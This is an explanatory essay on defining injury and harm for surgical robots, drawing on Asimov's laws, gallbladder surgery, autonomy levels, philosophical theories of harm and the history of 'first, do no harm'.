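# Defining harm and injury for surgical robots and other high-stakes AI systems

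## Why can a surgical robot not simply be told never to injure anyone?

Under the First Law of Robotics, a rule the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his stories, a robot must not injure a person, and must not let a person come to harm by failing to act. Two further laws, about obeying orders and self-preservation, rank below it. Asimov worked out the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". He used them to create plots, but engineers and philosophers still refer to them when they ask how to keep a machine from hurting people.

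A surgical robot, which holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body, cannot obey Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The robot injures the patient by cutting living tissue when it operates, but if it does nothing, the untreated disease harms the patient.

Removing one of the two bans does not fix the rule. A robot bound only by the ban on injuring would never operate, and it could still find a way to harm people. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", officials obtain robots without the ban on inaction, because ordinary ones keep "rescuing" workers from harmless doses of gamma radiation. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study of the stories as thought experiments in design, explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and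 would then be free to let it fall. A robot bound only by the ban on inaction would have too much freedom, since it could make any cut that it expected to prevent something worse. In Asimov's later novels, harm through action generally counts for more than harm through inaction when the two are about equal. That resembles the caution of a surgeon who decides not to operate in a doubtful case, but it assumes that somebody has already measured both harms.

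In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, according to Writing Atlas' summary, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a damaging operation on a patient it takes for a human being. The refusal is easy to defend because the operation is meant to make the patient mortal, not to treat an illness. But ordinary surgery damages the body in order to cure it.

### The gallbladder as a test case

Gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy, shows the difficulty within a few centimetres of tissue. The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. The cystic duct, a short tube, connects it to the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the gut. Below that junction, the channel is called the common bile duct. The cystic artery, a small vessel, supplies the gallbladder with blood. When gallstones cause pain or infection, surgeons usually remove the whole gallbladder, working with a camera and long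 instruments through a few small cuts in the abdominal wall.

Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti*, a Czech report on two operations on live pigs in 2026, describes how a surgeon at a console steered a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladder. The robot gripped the gallbladder and pulled it aside, dissected the hepatocystic triangle (the tissue that hides the gallbladder's duct and artery), exposed both, and freed the organ from the liver. Before anyone cuts the duct and artery, the team confirms the critical view of safety, a check that protects the bile ducts.

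To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon intentionally cuts the skin, clips and divides the cystic duct and the cystic artery, and takes out the organ. The surgeon must not cut the common bile duct, which runs millimetres away, because that can spill bile into the abdomen and leave the patient needing major repair surgery. The scissors close with the same force and speed in both places. Engineers can make a factory arm safer by limiting how hard it may touch a worker, because nobody wants the arm to hit the worker at all. In surgery, a limit on force or speed that prevented the injury would also prevent the treatment. Whether a cut is an injury depends on which structure is between the blades and what the operation is for.

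### Injury, harm and wrongdoing

People often use "injury", "harm" and "wrong" interchangeably, and Asimov switches from "injure" to "harm" within a sentence, but the words need separate meanings in surgery. An injury is damage to a person's body or its functions, even if nobody intended it or the person benefits from it. Every cholecystectomy therefore injures the patient. Damage that is part of the surgical plan is intended injury, and any other damage is unintended injury, whether or not anyone was at fault. In the second pig, for example, a little bile leaked and the liver bed bled, and the team dealt with both immediately.

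Something harms a person when it leaves them worse off than a stated baseline, such as no operation or the same operation done competently. Wrongdoing depends on what people owe one another. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused does wrong even if the patient recovers perfectly. A careful surgeon who cuts the common bile duct because the patient's anatomy is highly unusual may injure and harm the patient without doing wrong.

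A robot can also harm a patient without injuring her. *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot called Jasmine that completes its planned operation but misses a treatable cancerous growth beside the target while no surgeon is supervising. The patient goes home after three days. Six months later she returns with pain and bleeding, and the growth is much larger. Jasmine cut nothing that it should have spared, so a ban on injury does not cover this case. Yet the patient is plainly worse off than if somebody had noticed the growth during the operation. Nobody had told her that an AI-assisted robot would operate, either, which wronged her regardless of the outcome.

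Clarke remarks that defining injury and harm is "particularly problematic", and gives an example from Asimov's first robot story. The robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. He has hurt her, but nobody would call the rescue a violation of Asimov's First Law. Two later commentators tried to explain why in Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, and their answers also apply fairly well to surgery.

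Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, proposed that the harm that matters is often "net-harm". Drilling a child's tooth hurts her but spares her something worse. By this standard, a robot could make the planned cuts of a gallbladder removal. But the standard could also excuse careless injuries. Suppose the surgeon nicks the common bile duct through carelessness, repairs it, and sends home a patient who is still better off than with an infected gallbladder. The patient has suffered net harm compared with a competent operation, but not compared with no operation. A rule against net harm therefore needs a stated baseline, and philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. Lin also noted that a tally of net harm may have to include a huge range of future effects. A character in Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* had earlier joked about a version of the First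 Law that lets a robot hurt people if it can prove that this is for their "ultimate good".

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, drew on the structure of a legal claim to separate a violation "on its face" from one that calls for a remedy. A boxer's punch looks like battery, but no court would find battery, because the opponent consented by stepping into the ring. Without some such distinction, he added, a robot could not drag an injured person out of a burning building, since moving them causes pain. Applied to surgery, this means each cut counts as an injury that then needs a justification. This approach suits a machine better than a forecast of net benefit because the plan and the consent exist before the first incision, and software can store them. But the consent form gives only the name of an organ, such as the gallbladder, and somebody still has to translate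 that name into a boundary in wet, moving tissue.

### Why a machine needs an operational definition

An operational definition states which observations or measurements decide whether a word applies. For example, a hospital ward might define "fever" as any temperature above 38 °C. Surgeons work without such a definition of "injury". A trainee who hears "don't injure the patient" understands it to mean no damage beyond what the operation needs, and learns what damage is needed through years of watching and assisting.

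Clarke retells a story about a robot that lacks this shared background. It is told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly", but it is far stronger than a person and pulls harder than the human intended, bending the bar and ruining a control mechanism. A surgeon who asks an assistant to hold the gallbladder firmly relies on the same unspoken sense of proportion, because too little pull leaves the duct hidden and too much tears the tissue.

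For gallbladder removal, surgeons have turned part of their knowledge into conditions they can check. The critical view of safety has three: the hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue, the lower part of the gallbladder is separated from the liver, and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. A person can check each condition on the camera image, and a machine could too, at least in principle. "Safe to cut" would then have a meaning that did not depend on a feel for the situation.

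A definition this precise can still fail when the software misidentifies tissue. Software that has labelled the common bile duct "cystic duct" will cut it and record a correct operation with no unintended injury. Human surgeons make the same mistake, which is a classic cause of the worst bile duct injuries. A usable definition therefore has to refer to the tissue itself, treat the label only as evidence, and specify how strong that evidence must be before the robot cuts. It also has to specify how long after surgery to check for injury, because heat from a cautery tool can weaken a duct that looks sound on the day but leaks some days later.

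### Who controls the instruments

For some life-and-death decisions, such as helping a dying person to end their life so that their organs can save others, Clarke suggested the practical solution of keeping robots out of the operating theatre. Hospitals now use robots in surgery, with a surgeon at the controls. *I, Robotic Surgeon* (Spillman and Sade, 2014), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, applies Asimov's three laws to this arrangement by treating the robot's autonomy as residing in the surgeon. "Injure a human being" becomes "harm a patient", and the first law becomes the familiar medical duty not to cause harm intentionally.

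Spillman and Sade apply the ban on inaction to training, asking whether surgeons who never learned robotic methods would let patients come to harm. Leaving the robot out of training is ethically neutral if it is no better or worse than conventional methods, but harms future patients if the robot lets more of them have complex operations with shorter recoveries. They thought there was too little evidence to decide. Their approach works for a machine that only follows a surgeon's hands, because the surgeon already knows which cuts count as treatment. But it leaves the definition of harm to the surgeon, so it cannot guide a machine that makes some of the choices itself.

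A machine's autonomy level is how many of the choices it makes itself. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level scale that later writers have adapted. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used levels 1 to 5 to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. The table follows their classification for levels 1 to 3. The gallbladder example at level 5 comes from Jones and Bramstedt.

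| Level | Name | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing on its own | Fully human-controlled devices |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves instruments under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue along a treatment map |
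| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs even complex procedures with minimal human input | None among the robots that Lee and colleagues found |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Makes all decisions and performs the whole operation | Gallbladder removal without human help (hypothetical) |

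Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues identified up to December 2023, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Hospital practice has not changed much since. In September 2026, Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* reported that a surgeon still controls the camera and instruments on da Vinci systems and remains responsible for the procedure. In research, robots have worked through the steps of a gallbladder removal on their own, on tissue outside the body and reportedly in a pig.

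The claim that surgeons do the cutting has exceptions. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, point out that lasers already reshape the cornea, robots mill bone and radiosurgery machines destroy targets in the brain, all as programmed sequences under a clinician's supervision. They class such bone milling as level 4, while Lee and colleagues class it as level 3, so the levels are less precise than they look. In all these cases a person approves the plan in advance, and the target more or less keeps its shape. Bone stays where the scan showed it, so the permitted damage can be defined as a volume in coordinates. A fixed volume would not work for the gallbladder, which shifts and stretches every time an instrument pulls on it.

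The definition of injury matters more as control moves to software. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides a medical machine's autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. At level 1, the surgeon can decide what "injury" means for all four. A machine that only executes a cut needs a stopping point. One that generates the plan needs a specification of what to spare, and one that monitors the result needs criteria for detecting damage. Software has begun to take over some of this work. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a robot whose AI identifies the tissues inside the eye and uses them to guide the arms. Whoever chose the tissue classes and safety margins for such a system has partly defined injury, perhaps without realising it.

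Making the surgeon the final decision-maker may be adequate for today's robots, but Lee and colleagues doubt it will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. Jones and Bramstedt want a surgeon to supervise for now, with the power to override or stop the robot, and they want the robot to signal when it cannot determine what to do. That is sensible, but the software's criteria for signalling then need to match the supervisor's. The robot also cannot simply stop whenever it is uncertain, because stopping while a vessel is bleeding in an open abdomen would let the patient come to harm.

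## Is a successful operation a harm to the patient?

After a successful gallbladder removal, the patient has a few small wounds, a sore abdomen and no gallbladder. She also no longer has attacks of pain from gallstones. The operation injured her, but whether it harmed her depends on which philosophical definition of harm one uses.

### What philosophers mean by harm

The most widely held definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, not with how the person was before. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg write that an event e harms a person if she "would have been better off if e had not occurred". They describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness until his mother, who does not want him to get well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before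 he took it, but he would have recovered without it, so his mother harmed him.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of criminal law, described harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things in which she has a stake, such as her health or her ability to work. He also relied on a comparison to decide whether those interests had been set back, and Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, lists him as an influential defender of the counterfactual view. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, notes that Feinberg's legal sense of harm, meant for the criminal law, also requires a wrong that violates somebody's rights. A surgeon who damages a duct through sheer bad luck sets back the patient's interests but does not harm her in that legal sense.

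Seana Shiffrin, who teaches philosophy and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks it is a mistake to define harm by comparison. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on her earlier work illustrate her objection with hypothetical scores for well-being. On a comparative account, someone who ends up at 421 instead of 422 has been harmed, while someone who ends up at 0 instead of −5 has benefited. Most people think that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. Shiffrin asks why it should, if harm is only a step down on the same scale.

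Shiffrin, as quoted by Rabenberg, defines a harm as a condition so foreign to a person that it produces "a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and one's will". Pain is the obvious example. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, says that one harms people by causing them "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". She presents this as sufficient for harming someone, but not necessary. Neither definition compares the person's condition with a baseline, so what Shiffrin and Harman call harm is closer to injury, with pain and distress added, than to being worse off.

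### A clean operation and a repaired duct

On the counterfactual account, the clean operation benefits the patient if her gallstones would otherwise have gone on hurting her. But many people have gallstones that never cause symptoms. Even a faultless operation on one of these people leaves her with wounds, a week or two of soreness and no benefit. She would have been better off without the operation, so on this account it harmed her. Feinberg's definition leads to the same results once we weigh the patient's interest in comfort now against her interest in health later.

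On Harman's definition, even the useful operation is harmful, because it causes pain. Shiffrin defends a similarly surprising verdict about amputation. Judith Jarvis Thomson, another moral philosopher, had denied that a surgeon harms someone by amputating a leg to prevent something worse. Shiffrin replies that the surgeon does harm the patient but may be justified in doing so. The loss of the leg calls for pain relief and a prosthesis, and amputating it needs the same kind of justification as any other harm. This reasoning applies to the pain after a gallbladder removal, but less well to the missing organ, since most people digest their food normally without a gallbladder and it is hard to see how its absence would conflict with anyone's will.

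Relying on the will is awkward in surgery, where the patient is unconscious. Rabenberg imagines that someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it perfectly. He thinks this person harmed you, although your will was not involved. One could answer that you would have objected if awake, but Rabenberg says that breaking the arm of a man too depressed to have any wishes would still harm him. A robot that tore a patient's liver and mended it before she woke would raise the same problem.

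In the earlier example, a surgeon cuts the patient's common bile duct by mistake and repairs it, and she still ends up better off than she was with her gallstones. On the counterfactual account, the operation benefited her because she would have been worse off without it, but the cut harmed her because she would have been better off without that. If a rule forbids "harm" without specifying which event to assess, the robot's makers can assess only the operation and say that the patient wasn't harmed.

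*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) tries to answer two objections that bear on this case. Critics say the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting her, and that it counts several harms where there is only one. The second objection would matter to anyone reading a robot's log, which might record the slip as one movement or as forty.

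It is simpler to keep the whole operation as the event and change the baseline it is compared with. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. For the patient with the repaired duct, comparing the operation with standard clinical policy shows how the slip left her worse off.

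By Harman's definition, someone who successfully repairs a cut bile duct may still harm the patient. The usual repair for a bad cut joins the duct to a loop of bowel. This works, but the join can later narrow or become infected. Rabenberg imagines a magician who replaces your torn-off arm with a mediocre one that hurts whenever you raise it. The magician caused that discomfort, so by Harman's definition he harmed you, though most people would thank him. Harman's answer to such cases is that the benefactor only kept the person out of a worse state. Rabenberg accepts this answer for some cases but not for the arm, because having a mediocre arm is a new state that the magician brought about.

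### Harm in one respect and harm on balance

Some of the disagreement about the clean operation arises because "harm" has two meanings. Harm in one respect, which philosophers call "pro tanto" harm, is a setback considered by itself. Harm on balance, or "overall" harm, means that the person is worse off once everything is counted. Johansson and Risberg's standard example is a painful operation that improves someone's life for many years, which is harmful in one respect but beneficial on balance.

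If "do no harm" is an absolute rule, it has to mean harm on balance, compared with a competent operation. A rule against harm in any respect would prohibit the first incision. If the baseline were no operation, the rule would allow careless injuries whenever the patient still benefited overall, just as Lin's net-harm standard could. It would allow more of them when the gallbladder was dangerously infected than when it was mildly troublesome, because the patient with the infection has more to gain from surgery.

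That baseline has to be the same for every option the robot considers. Johansson and Risberg retell a case by Erik Carlson in which Batman chooses between four buttons, and the same problem arises with four surgical plans. Plan A would leave the patient very well off, plan B slightly less well off, plan C very badly off and plan D worse still. Suppose the robot's alternative to B is A, and its alternative to C is D. The counterfactual account then implies that B harms the patient but C does not, so a robot forbidden to harm would have to reject B and could go ahead with C. Measuring all four plans against one fixed standard of surgery avoids this absurd result.

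The concept of harm in one respect is still useful in a rule that requires a justification for harm rather than forbidding it. Shiffrin holds that it is often permissible to inflict a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but that inflicting harm merely to make someone better off is much harder to justify without her agreement. If a surgeon operates on a healthy patient without asking her, Shiffrin thinks the patient could demand compensation for the harm even if she is glad of the result. A patient whom the surgeon rescued from something worse could not reasonably do so. Removing an infected gallbladder is a rescue of this kind, while cosmetic surgery is not. A robot that followed this reasoning would treat each cut as something that needs a justification, as Calo suggested, and preventing an infection from spreading would be a better justification than improving the patient's appearance.

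### The patient who would have died anyway

The philosopher Ben Bradley considers two objections to the counterfactual account very serious. One is preemption, in which someone causes a bad result when something at least as bad would have happened anyway. In Johansson and Risberg's example, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. Otherwise he would have sprayed both, although he could have left Batman alone. Batman is no worse off than he would have been, so on the counterfactual account the Joker did not harm him. Johansson and Risberg add that Batman would not have been better off in any single respect, so the natural counterfactual test for harm in one respect doesn't count the spraying as harm either.

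Suppose a robot tears the artery to a patient's liver and she bleeds to death at noon. Nobody knew that a weak spot in her aorta, the body's main artery, would have burst that evening and killed her. On the counterfactual account, she lost only an afternoon of life. On Harman's definition, the robot harmed her simply because it caused her death. Shiffrin thinks it would ordinarily be harmful and wrong to kill an innocent person even if somebody else would have killed her immediately. But she thinks comparisons can matter when choosing between victims. If someone must harm one of two people, and one of them will suffer that harm whatever happens, that is a reason to spare the other.

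Surgeons more often meet a patient who will die unless somebody operates. If the robot tears this patient's artery and she dies, she is no worse off than she would have been without an operation, so under that baseline almost nothing a robot did to the sickest patients would count as harm. Comparing the result with a competent operation avoids this problem, because a competent surgeon might have saved her. That comparison does not help much with the patient whose aorta was about to burst, since nobody was going to save her.

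Defenders of the counterfactual account have tried to choose the comparison more carefully. Klocksiem, in a passage that Johansson and Risberg quote, says there may be no single way things would have gone otherwise, so whether something is harmful depends on context. When discussing how the Joker treated Batman, we might naturally compare the spraying with leaving him alone. Johansson and Risberg object that a person has to act or not act, and cannot do something relative to one context while refraining relative to another. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes that each situation raises a question about what is good for someone, and that only some of the available acts are relevant to answering it. That could also make "leave Batman alone" the right comparison. Neither approach obviously supports the verdict about the torn artery, because no act open to the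 robot would have kept the patient alive past the evening.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a military version in which a drone bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for the rebel camp next to it. The rebels were about to kill every refugee anyway. The three researchers share the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees, and they use a causal model to reach that answer. Rule-writers have a further reason to want this answer, because on the counterfactual account a robot would have less reason to protect an artery as its forecast for the patient got worse, and the forecast might be wrong.

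### The robot that declines to operate

Bradley's other objection concerns the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. In Bradley's version, as Hanna (2016) gives it in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, which Bradley finds implausible. Johansson and Risberg report that Hanna and other philosophers accept that Batman's decision was harmful, but they themselves think the case is unclear enough to justify suspending judgement. A surgical robot cannot suspend judgement in the same way, because waiting might also be wrong.

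If a robot declines to remove an infected gallbladder and nobody else steps in, the patient ends up worse off than if the robot had operated, so on the counterfactual account the refusal harmed her. If a surgeon takes over ten minutes later and the operation goes well, the refusal probably did her no harm. A robot that is unsure of the anatomy can therefore decline much more safely in a hospital with a surgeon on call.

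Golf clubs are a poor model for surgery because Robin had nothing wrong with him, while the patient has an infection. On Shiffrin's account, the infection is already a harm, whether or not any person caused it, so relieving it is different from giving her a present. Shiffrin even thinks it plausible that a person harms you by not relieving your suffering when they easily could, although you are no worse off than before. On Harman's definition, whether this is a harm depends on whether doing nothing can cause pain. Beckers and colleagues point out that standard definitions of causation allow the lack of an action to be a cause.

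Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, answers the golf-club case by separating whether there is a harm from who is responsible for it. Robin could then be harmed by going without the clubs even though Batman did not harm him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this answer. The separation still suits a hospital, whatever its philosophical merits. Staff could record that a delay harmed a patient before asking whether the robot was supposed to be operating, whether it warned anyone, and whether a surgeon was free.

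Other defenders accept that failing to benefit people harms them, and conclude that harm should play a smaller part in ethics than philosophers usually give it. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) criticises the most developed defence of this kind, which is by the philosopher Neil Feit. If Feit is right, a robot that can operate on only one patient at a time would harm everyone else on the waiting list, so no design could make it comply with a flat ban on harm.

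People who agree that failing to treat a patient can be harmful may still disagree about the baseline for comparison. Beckers and colleagues imagine an AI system that reads brain scans and recommends surgery when it finds a tumour. It is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and he dies. His family says that a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. By the hospital's baseline, the system's failures to detect treatable tumours would not count as harm, however many there were, as long as it was more accurate overall than human readers. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and consider it an advantage of their definition that it allows for such disagreements.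 The people who run the system therefore have to choose a default, preferably before using it on patients.

### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

In 2012 Bradley concluded that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with "other more well-behaved notions". Johansson and Risberg quote him saying that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed burning things released.

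Bradley reached this view by asking what a good definition would have to do. Rabenberg lists seven requirements from Bradley's article, including that a definition should fit the clear cases, explain what all harms have in common, and avoid assuming that harming is always wrong. Bradley found no definition that met them all. He also suspected that moral feelings distort people's judgements, because they are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong. That should worry engineers who want to train software on hospital staff's opinions about which operations harmed the patient, because the software might learn whom the staff blamed instead.

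Johansson and Risberg reply that Bradley gave up too early. They propose that to harm someone is simply to affect her well-being adversely. They do not define "adversely affect", but they think people understand it well enough from other settings, as when a stock market crash hurts the economy even though another crash was on its way. Their proposal gives the expected answer about the Joker and leaves the golf clubs case as unclear as most people find it. It may well be correct, but a programmer can do very little with it without a test for an adverse effect, and Johansson and Risberg suspect that no single test exists.

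Alastair Norcross, another critic of the usual definitions, keeps the word "harm" but allows it only in comparisons. As Eggleston describes his view in *Some Acts Really Harm*, we can say that one act leaves a person worse off than a second act and better off than a third, but not that it simply harms her. Eggleston objects that someone could then truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully deny it the next. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) replies that some strangeness is to be expected because he meant to offer something radically different. Comparisons between named alternatives may be enough for a robot that chooses between surgical plans, but they are not enough for a hospital that has to tell a patient whether the robot harmed her.

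A rule-writer who accepted Bradley's proposal would list specific things to avoid, such as death, a cut through the common bile duct, a bile leak, severe pain or a second operation. Staff could check the patient's record for each one. Preemption would stop being a problem, because the artery is torn regardless of what would have happened to the aorta. Delays could have their own rule, without anyone first having to decide whether withholding treatment is "really" harm.

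However, the items on the list would need weights. A robot may have to risk a small bile leak to stop a serious bleed, and it is hard to explain why the bleed matters more without saying that it would leave the patient worse off. A rule-writer also can't remove the word "harm" from other people's rules. Beckers and colleagues found more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act.

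A list also omits any harm its writers did not think of. A list of cuts, leaks and bleeds would not cover the growth that the hypothetical robot Jasmine missed. A general rule against leaving patients worse off than a competent operation would have left them would cover it, if a competent surgeon would have noticed the growth.

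## How does professional ethics justify injuring a patient?

Surgeons have quoted the best-known rule in medicine, "first, do no harm", for at least two hundred years, even though their work requires cutting people open, so they must have meant something other than a ban on injury. Such a ban would be as unworkable for a surgeon as Asimov's First Law is for a surgical robot.

### Where "first, do no harm" comes from

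Many people wrongly trace the rule "first, do no harm" to the Hippocratic Oath, the ancient Greek pledge that some medical schools still use. In the translation that Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* gives, the Oath commits doctors to act for the benefit of their patients and to abstain from whatever is "deleterious and mischievous", but it does not put avoiding harm first. The closest match is in the *Epidemics*, another work that tradition assigns to Hippocrates, which tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". According to an editor's note in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Letters to the Editor*, the Greek text does not support the word "first".

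The origin of the Latin version, *primum non nocere*, is less clear. Cedric Smith (2005), in *Origin and uses of primum non nocere*, traced it to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician, through an 1860 book that credited him with it. Morris, in *Do no harm*, disputes this because he found no good evidence that Sydenham used the phrase, and he found it in medical books from well before 1860. His earliest medical example is an 1814 textbook by Alexis Boyer, a surgeon to Napoleon. The Christian writer Lactantius used almost the same words about justice in the early fourth century, saying that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good.

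Boyer was warning surgeons not to remove a cataract too early, when the operation could do more harm than good. In 1838 another French surgeon, Charles Deval, cited Boyer's precept to explain why he would never advise the operation for someone with a cataract in only one eye. Surgeons could not yet control infection, and the patient could still see with the other eye. Both men used the precept to decide whom to operate on and when, and neither took it to forbid cutting into an eye.

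### What the literal reading would forbid

Louis Lasagna, a twentieth-century American physician who helped rethink the Hippocratic Oath, objected that following "do no harm" literally would "deny important therapy to everyone", because only inert remedies are certain to cause no harm (Smith, quoted in the statistics blog post *The Application Matters*). Harvard Health extends the objection to blood tests, since a needle causes pain and bruising. Lasagna thought it more reasonable to ask doctors to balance possible gains against possible harm, and wished they could measure the probabilities better. Some statisticians have since tried to turn "do no harm" into a formula.

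Reading "first, do no harm" literally made more sense when doctors had little to offer. Longo and Armitage (2025), in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*, point out that before the twentieth century many treatments left patients worse off. Doing nothing was often the best choice then, but it is a bad choice today for a patient with an infected gallbladder and access to a competent surgeon.

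In 2013 the ethicist Daniel Sokol argued in the *British Medical Journal* that "first do no harm" would be more accurate as "first do no net harm". GIMBE (2013), an Italian publication that reported his proposal, explains that a doctor who took the original literally would have to give up almost all tests and treatments, because nearly all of them carry some risk. Sokol's version permits the planned cuts of a gallbladder removal but, like Lin's net-harm standard, it can also excuse careless ones. A surgeon can use a rule against net harm to decide whether to operate, but the rule also needs to include a standard for how well the operation is done.

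Nelson (1978), in *Primum Utilis Esse*, wanted to replace the maxim with "Above all, be useful" as medicine's first principle. Sensible Medicine's *Primum Non Nocere* defends the traditional wording because it makes fallible doctors pause, but agrees that nobody should read it as a ban on amputating a limb to save a life. It is reasonable to ask doctors to pause, since people have some sense of when a situation looks wrong, but a machine would need a way to identify which observations should make it pause.

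### From a ban on harm to a duty of due care

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the standard textbook of medical ethics, turned the maxim into a principle called non-maleficence. *Elective Impairment Minus Elective Disability*, an article about people who ask surgeons to amputate healthy limbs, quotes them: "One ought not to inflict evil or harm". Their other three principles are beneficence (the duty to do good), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice. All four are prima facie duties, meaning that each binds unless something weightier overrides it. A surgeon therefore always has a reason not to cut a patient, but other duties may outweigh it.

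Ethicists describe the balance between these duties differently. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* follows Beauchamp and Childress in giving each principle equal weight at the start of a discussion. Nikolic (2026), in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, reports that Beauchamp and Childress consider the duty not to harm generally stricter than the duty to benefit, though not absolute. This difference would affect whether a robot should attempt a risky dissection on a patient with mild symptoms. If the two duties weigh the same, a small expected net benefit is enough to proceed, but if avoiding harm counts for more, the expected benefit must exceed the expected harm by a clear margin.

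According to Nikolic, Beauchamp and Childress actually apply a standard of due care. A doctor may impose harm if she is seeking a proportionate good, pursues it competently, and can justify the risk by the expected benefit. Every surgeon would break a literal ban on harm with her first incision, but she breaches due care only if she operates without a good enough reason or enough skill. The careless surgeon who repairs the bile duct has still breached her duty, even if the patient is glad to have had the operation. A careful surgeon does not breach hers if a patient bleeds because of an invisible weakness in an artery. Courts ask a similar question when they apply a standard of care.

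In an essay on the maxim, Jonsen, another ethicist, wrote that due care takes account of both "the risk-benefit ratio and the benefit-detriment equation". The distinction is useful in surgery. When a surgeon removes a gallbladder, a bile leak is a risk, because most patients will never have one, while the loss of the organ is a certain detriment that the surgeon plans and the patient expects. Software that calculated only the probability of something going wrong would leave out the injuries that are sure to happen.

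According to Nikolic, whether an injury is proportionate depends on the size and likelihood of the benefit, the severity of the injury and whether it can heal, the alternatives, the patient's goals, the urgency, and the likely course of the disease without treatment. Most of these factors favor surgery for an infected gallbladder, but not for gallstones that have never caused symptoms, because those will probably cause no problems if left untreated.

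Nikolic does not think that anyone can turn these factors into a calculation, partly because doctors usually know the most likely result for a population but often have no reliable estimate for a particular patient, whose anatomy or earlier treatment may make her unlike the people in the studies. For the same reason, a robot with an excellent average record could be wrong about a patient with heavy scarring. Part of Nikolic's remedy is that the doctor should explain what she doesn't know and share the decision with the patient, whose consent is part of what makes the injury a treatment.

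Nikolic argues that the principle still prohibits some injuries despite its many exceptions, because the doctor must justify an injury by showing that a less injurious option was not available. For example, if four small cuts would treat a patient equally well, the principle would count against one long cut, even though either operation would leave her better off than no operation.

### Testing double effect on an incision

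Catholic theologians developed the doctrine of double effect to determine when someone may do something with both good and bad effects. A planned incision meets some of the doctrine's four conditions more easily than others.

First, the act must not be wrong in itself, which depends on how one describes it. "Cutting a person open" sounds wrong, while "opening the abdomen of a consenting patient to remove an infected organ" does not. But the second description sounds acceptable only because it already includes the reasons that are supposed to justify the cut.

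Second, the surgeon must intend only the good effect. She wants the patient to be well and has no wish to see them wounded. But she also intends the cut, in the ordinary sense of the word, because she chooses where to make it and would try again if the blade failed to open the skin.

Third, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. One can test this by imagining that the bad effect never happened and asking whether the plan would still work. If the patient woke with no pain and no scar, the operation would still have succeeded, so pain and scarring are side effects. But the surgeon could not have operated without cutting her skin, so the incision is a means and fails the condition. Taking out the gallbladder fails more clearly, because removing the organ is the treatment. Nikolic makes the same point about doctors who block a tumour's blood supply, which cures the patient by starving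 the tissue.

A defender of double effect could reply that the surgeon is aiming at the disease. Nikolic answers that this either erases the line between means and side effects or excuses any harm that someone can describe as aimed at a further good. The reply is also weak for an incision, because the skin being cut is healthy. A better reply is that the wound is not a bad effect in the relevant sense, because it harms the patient in one respect but benefits her on balance. That may well be true, but it assumes that we may weigh a part of the body against the whole, and double effect does not explain why we may.

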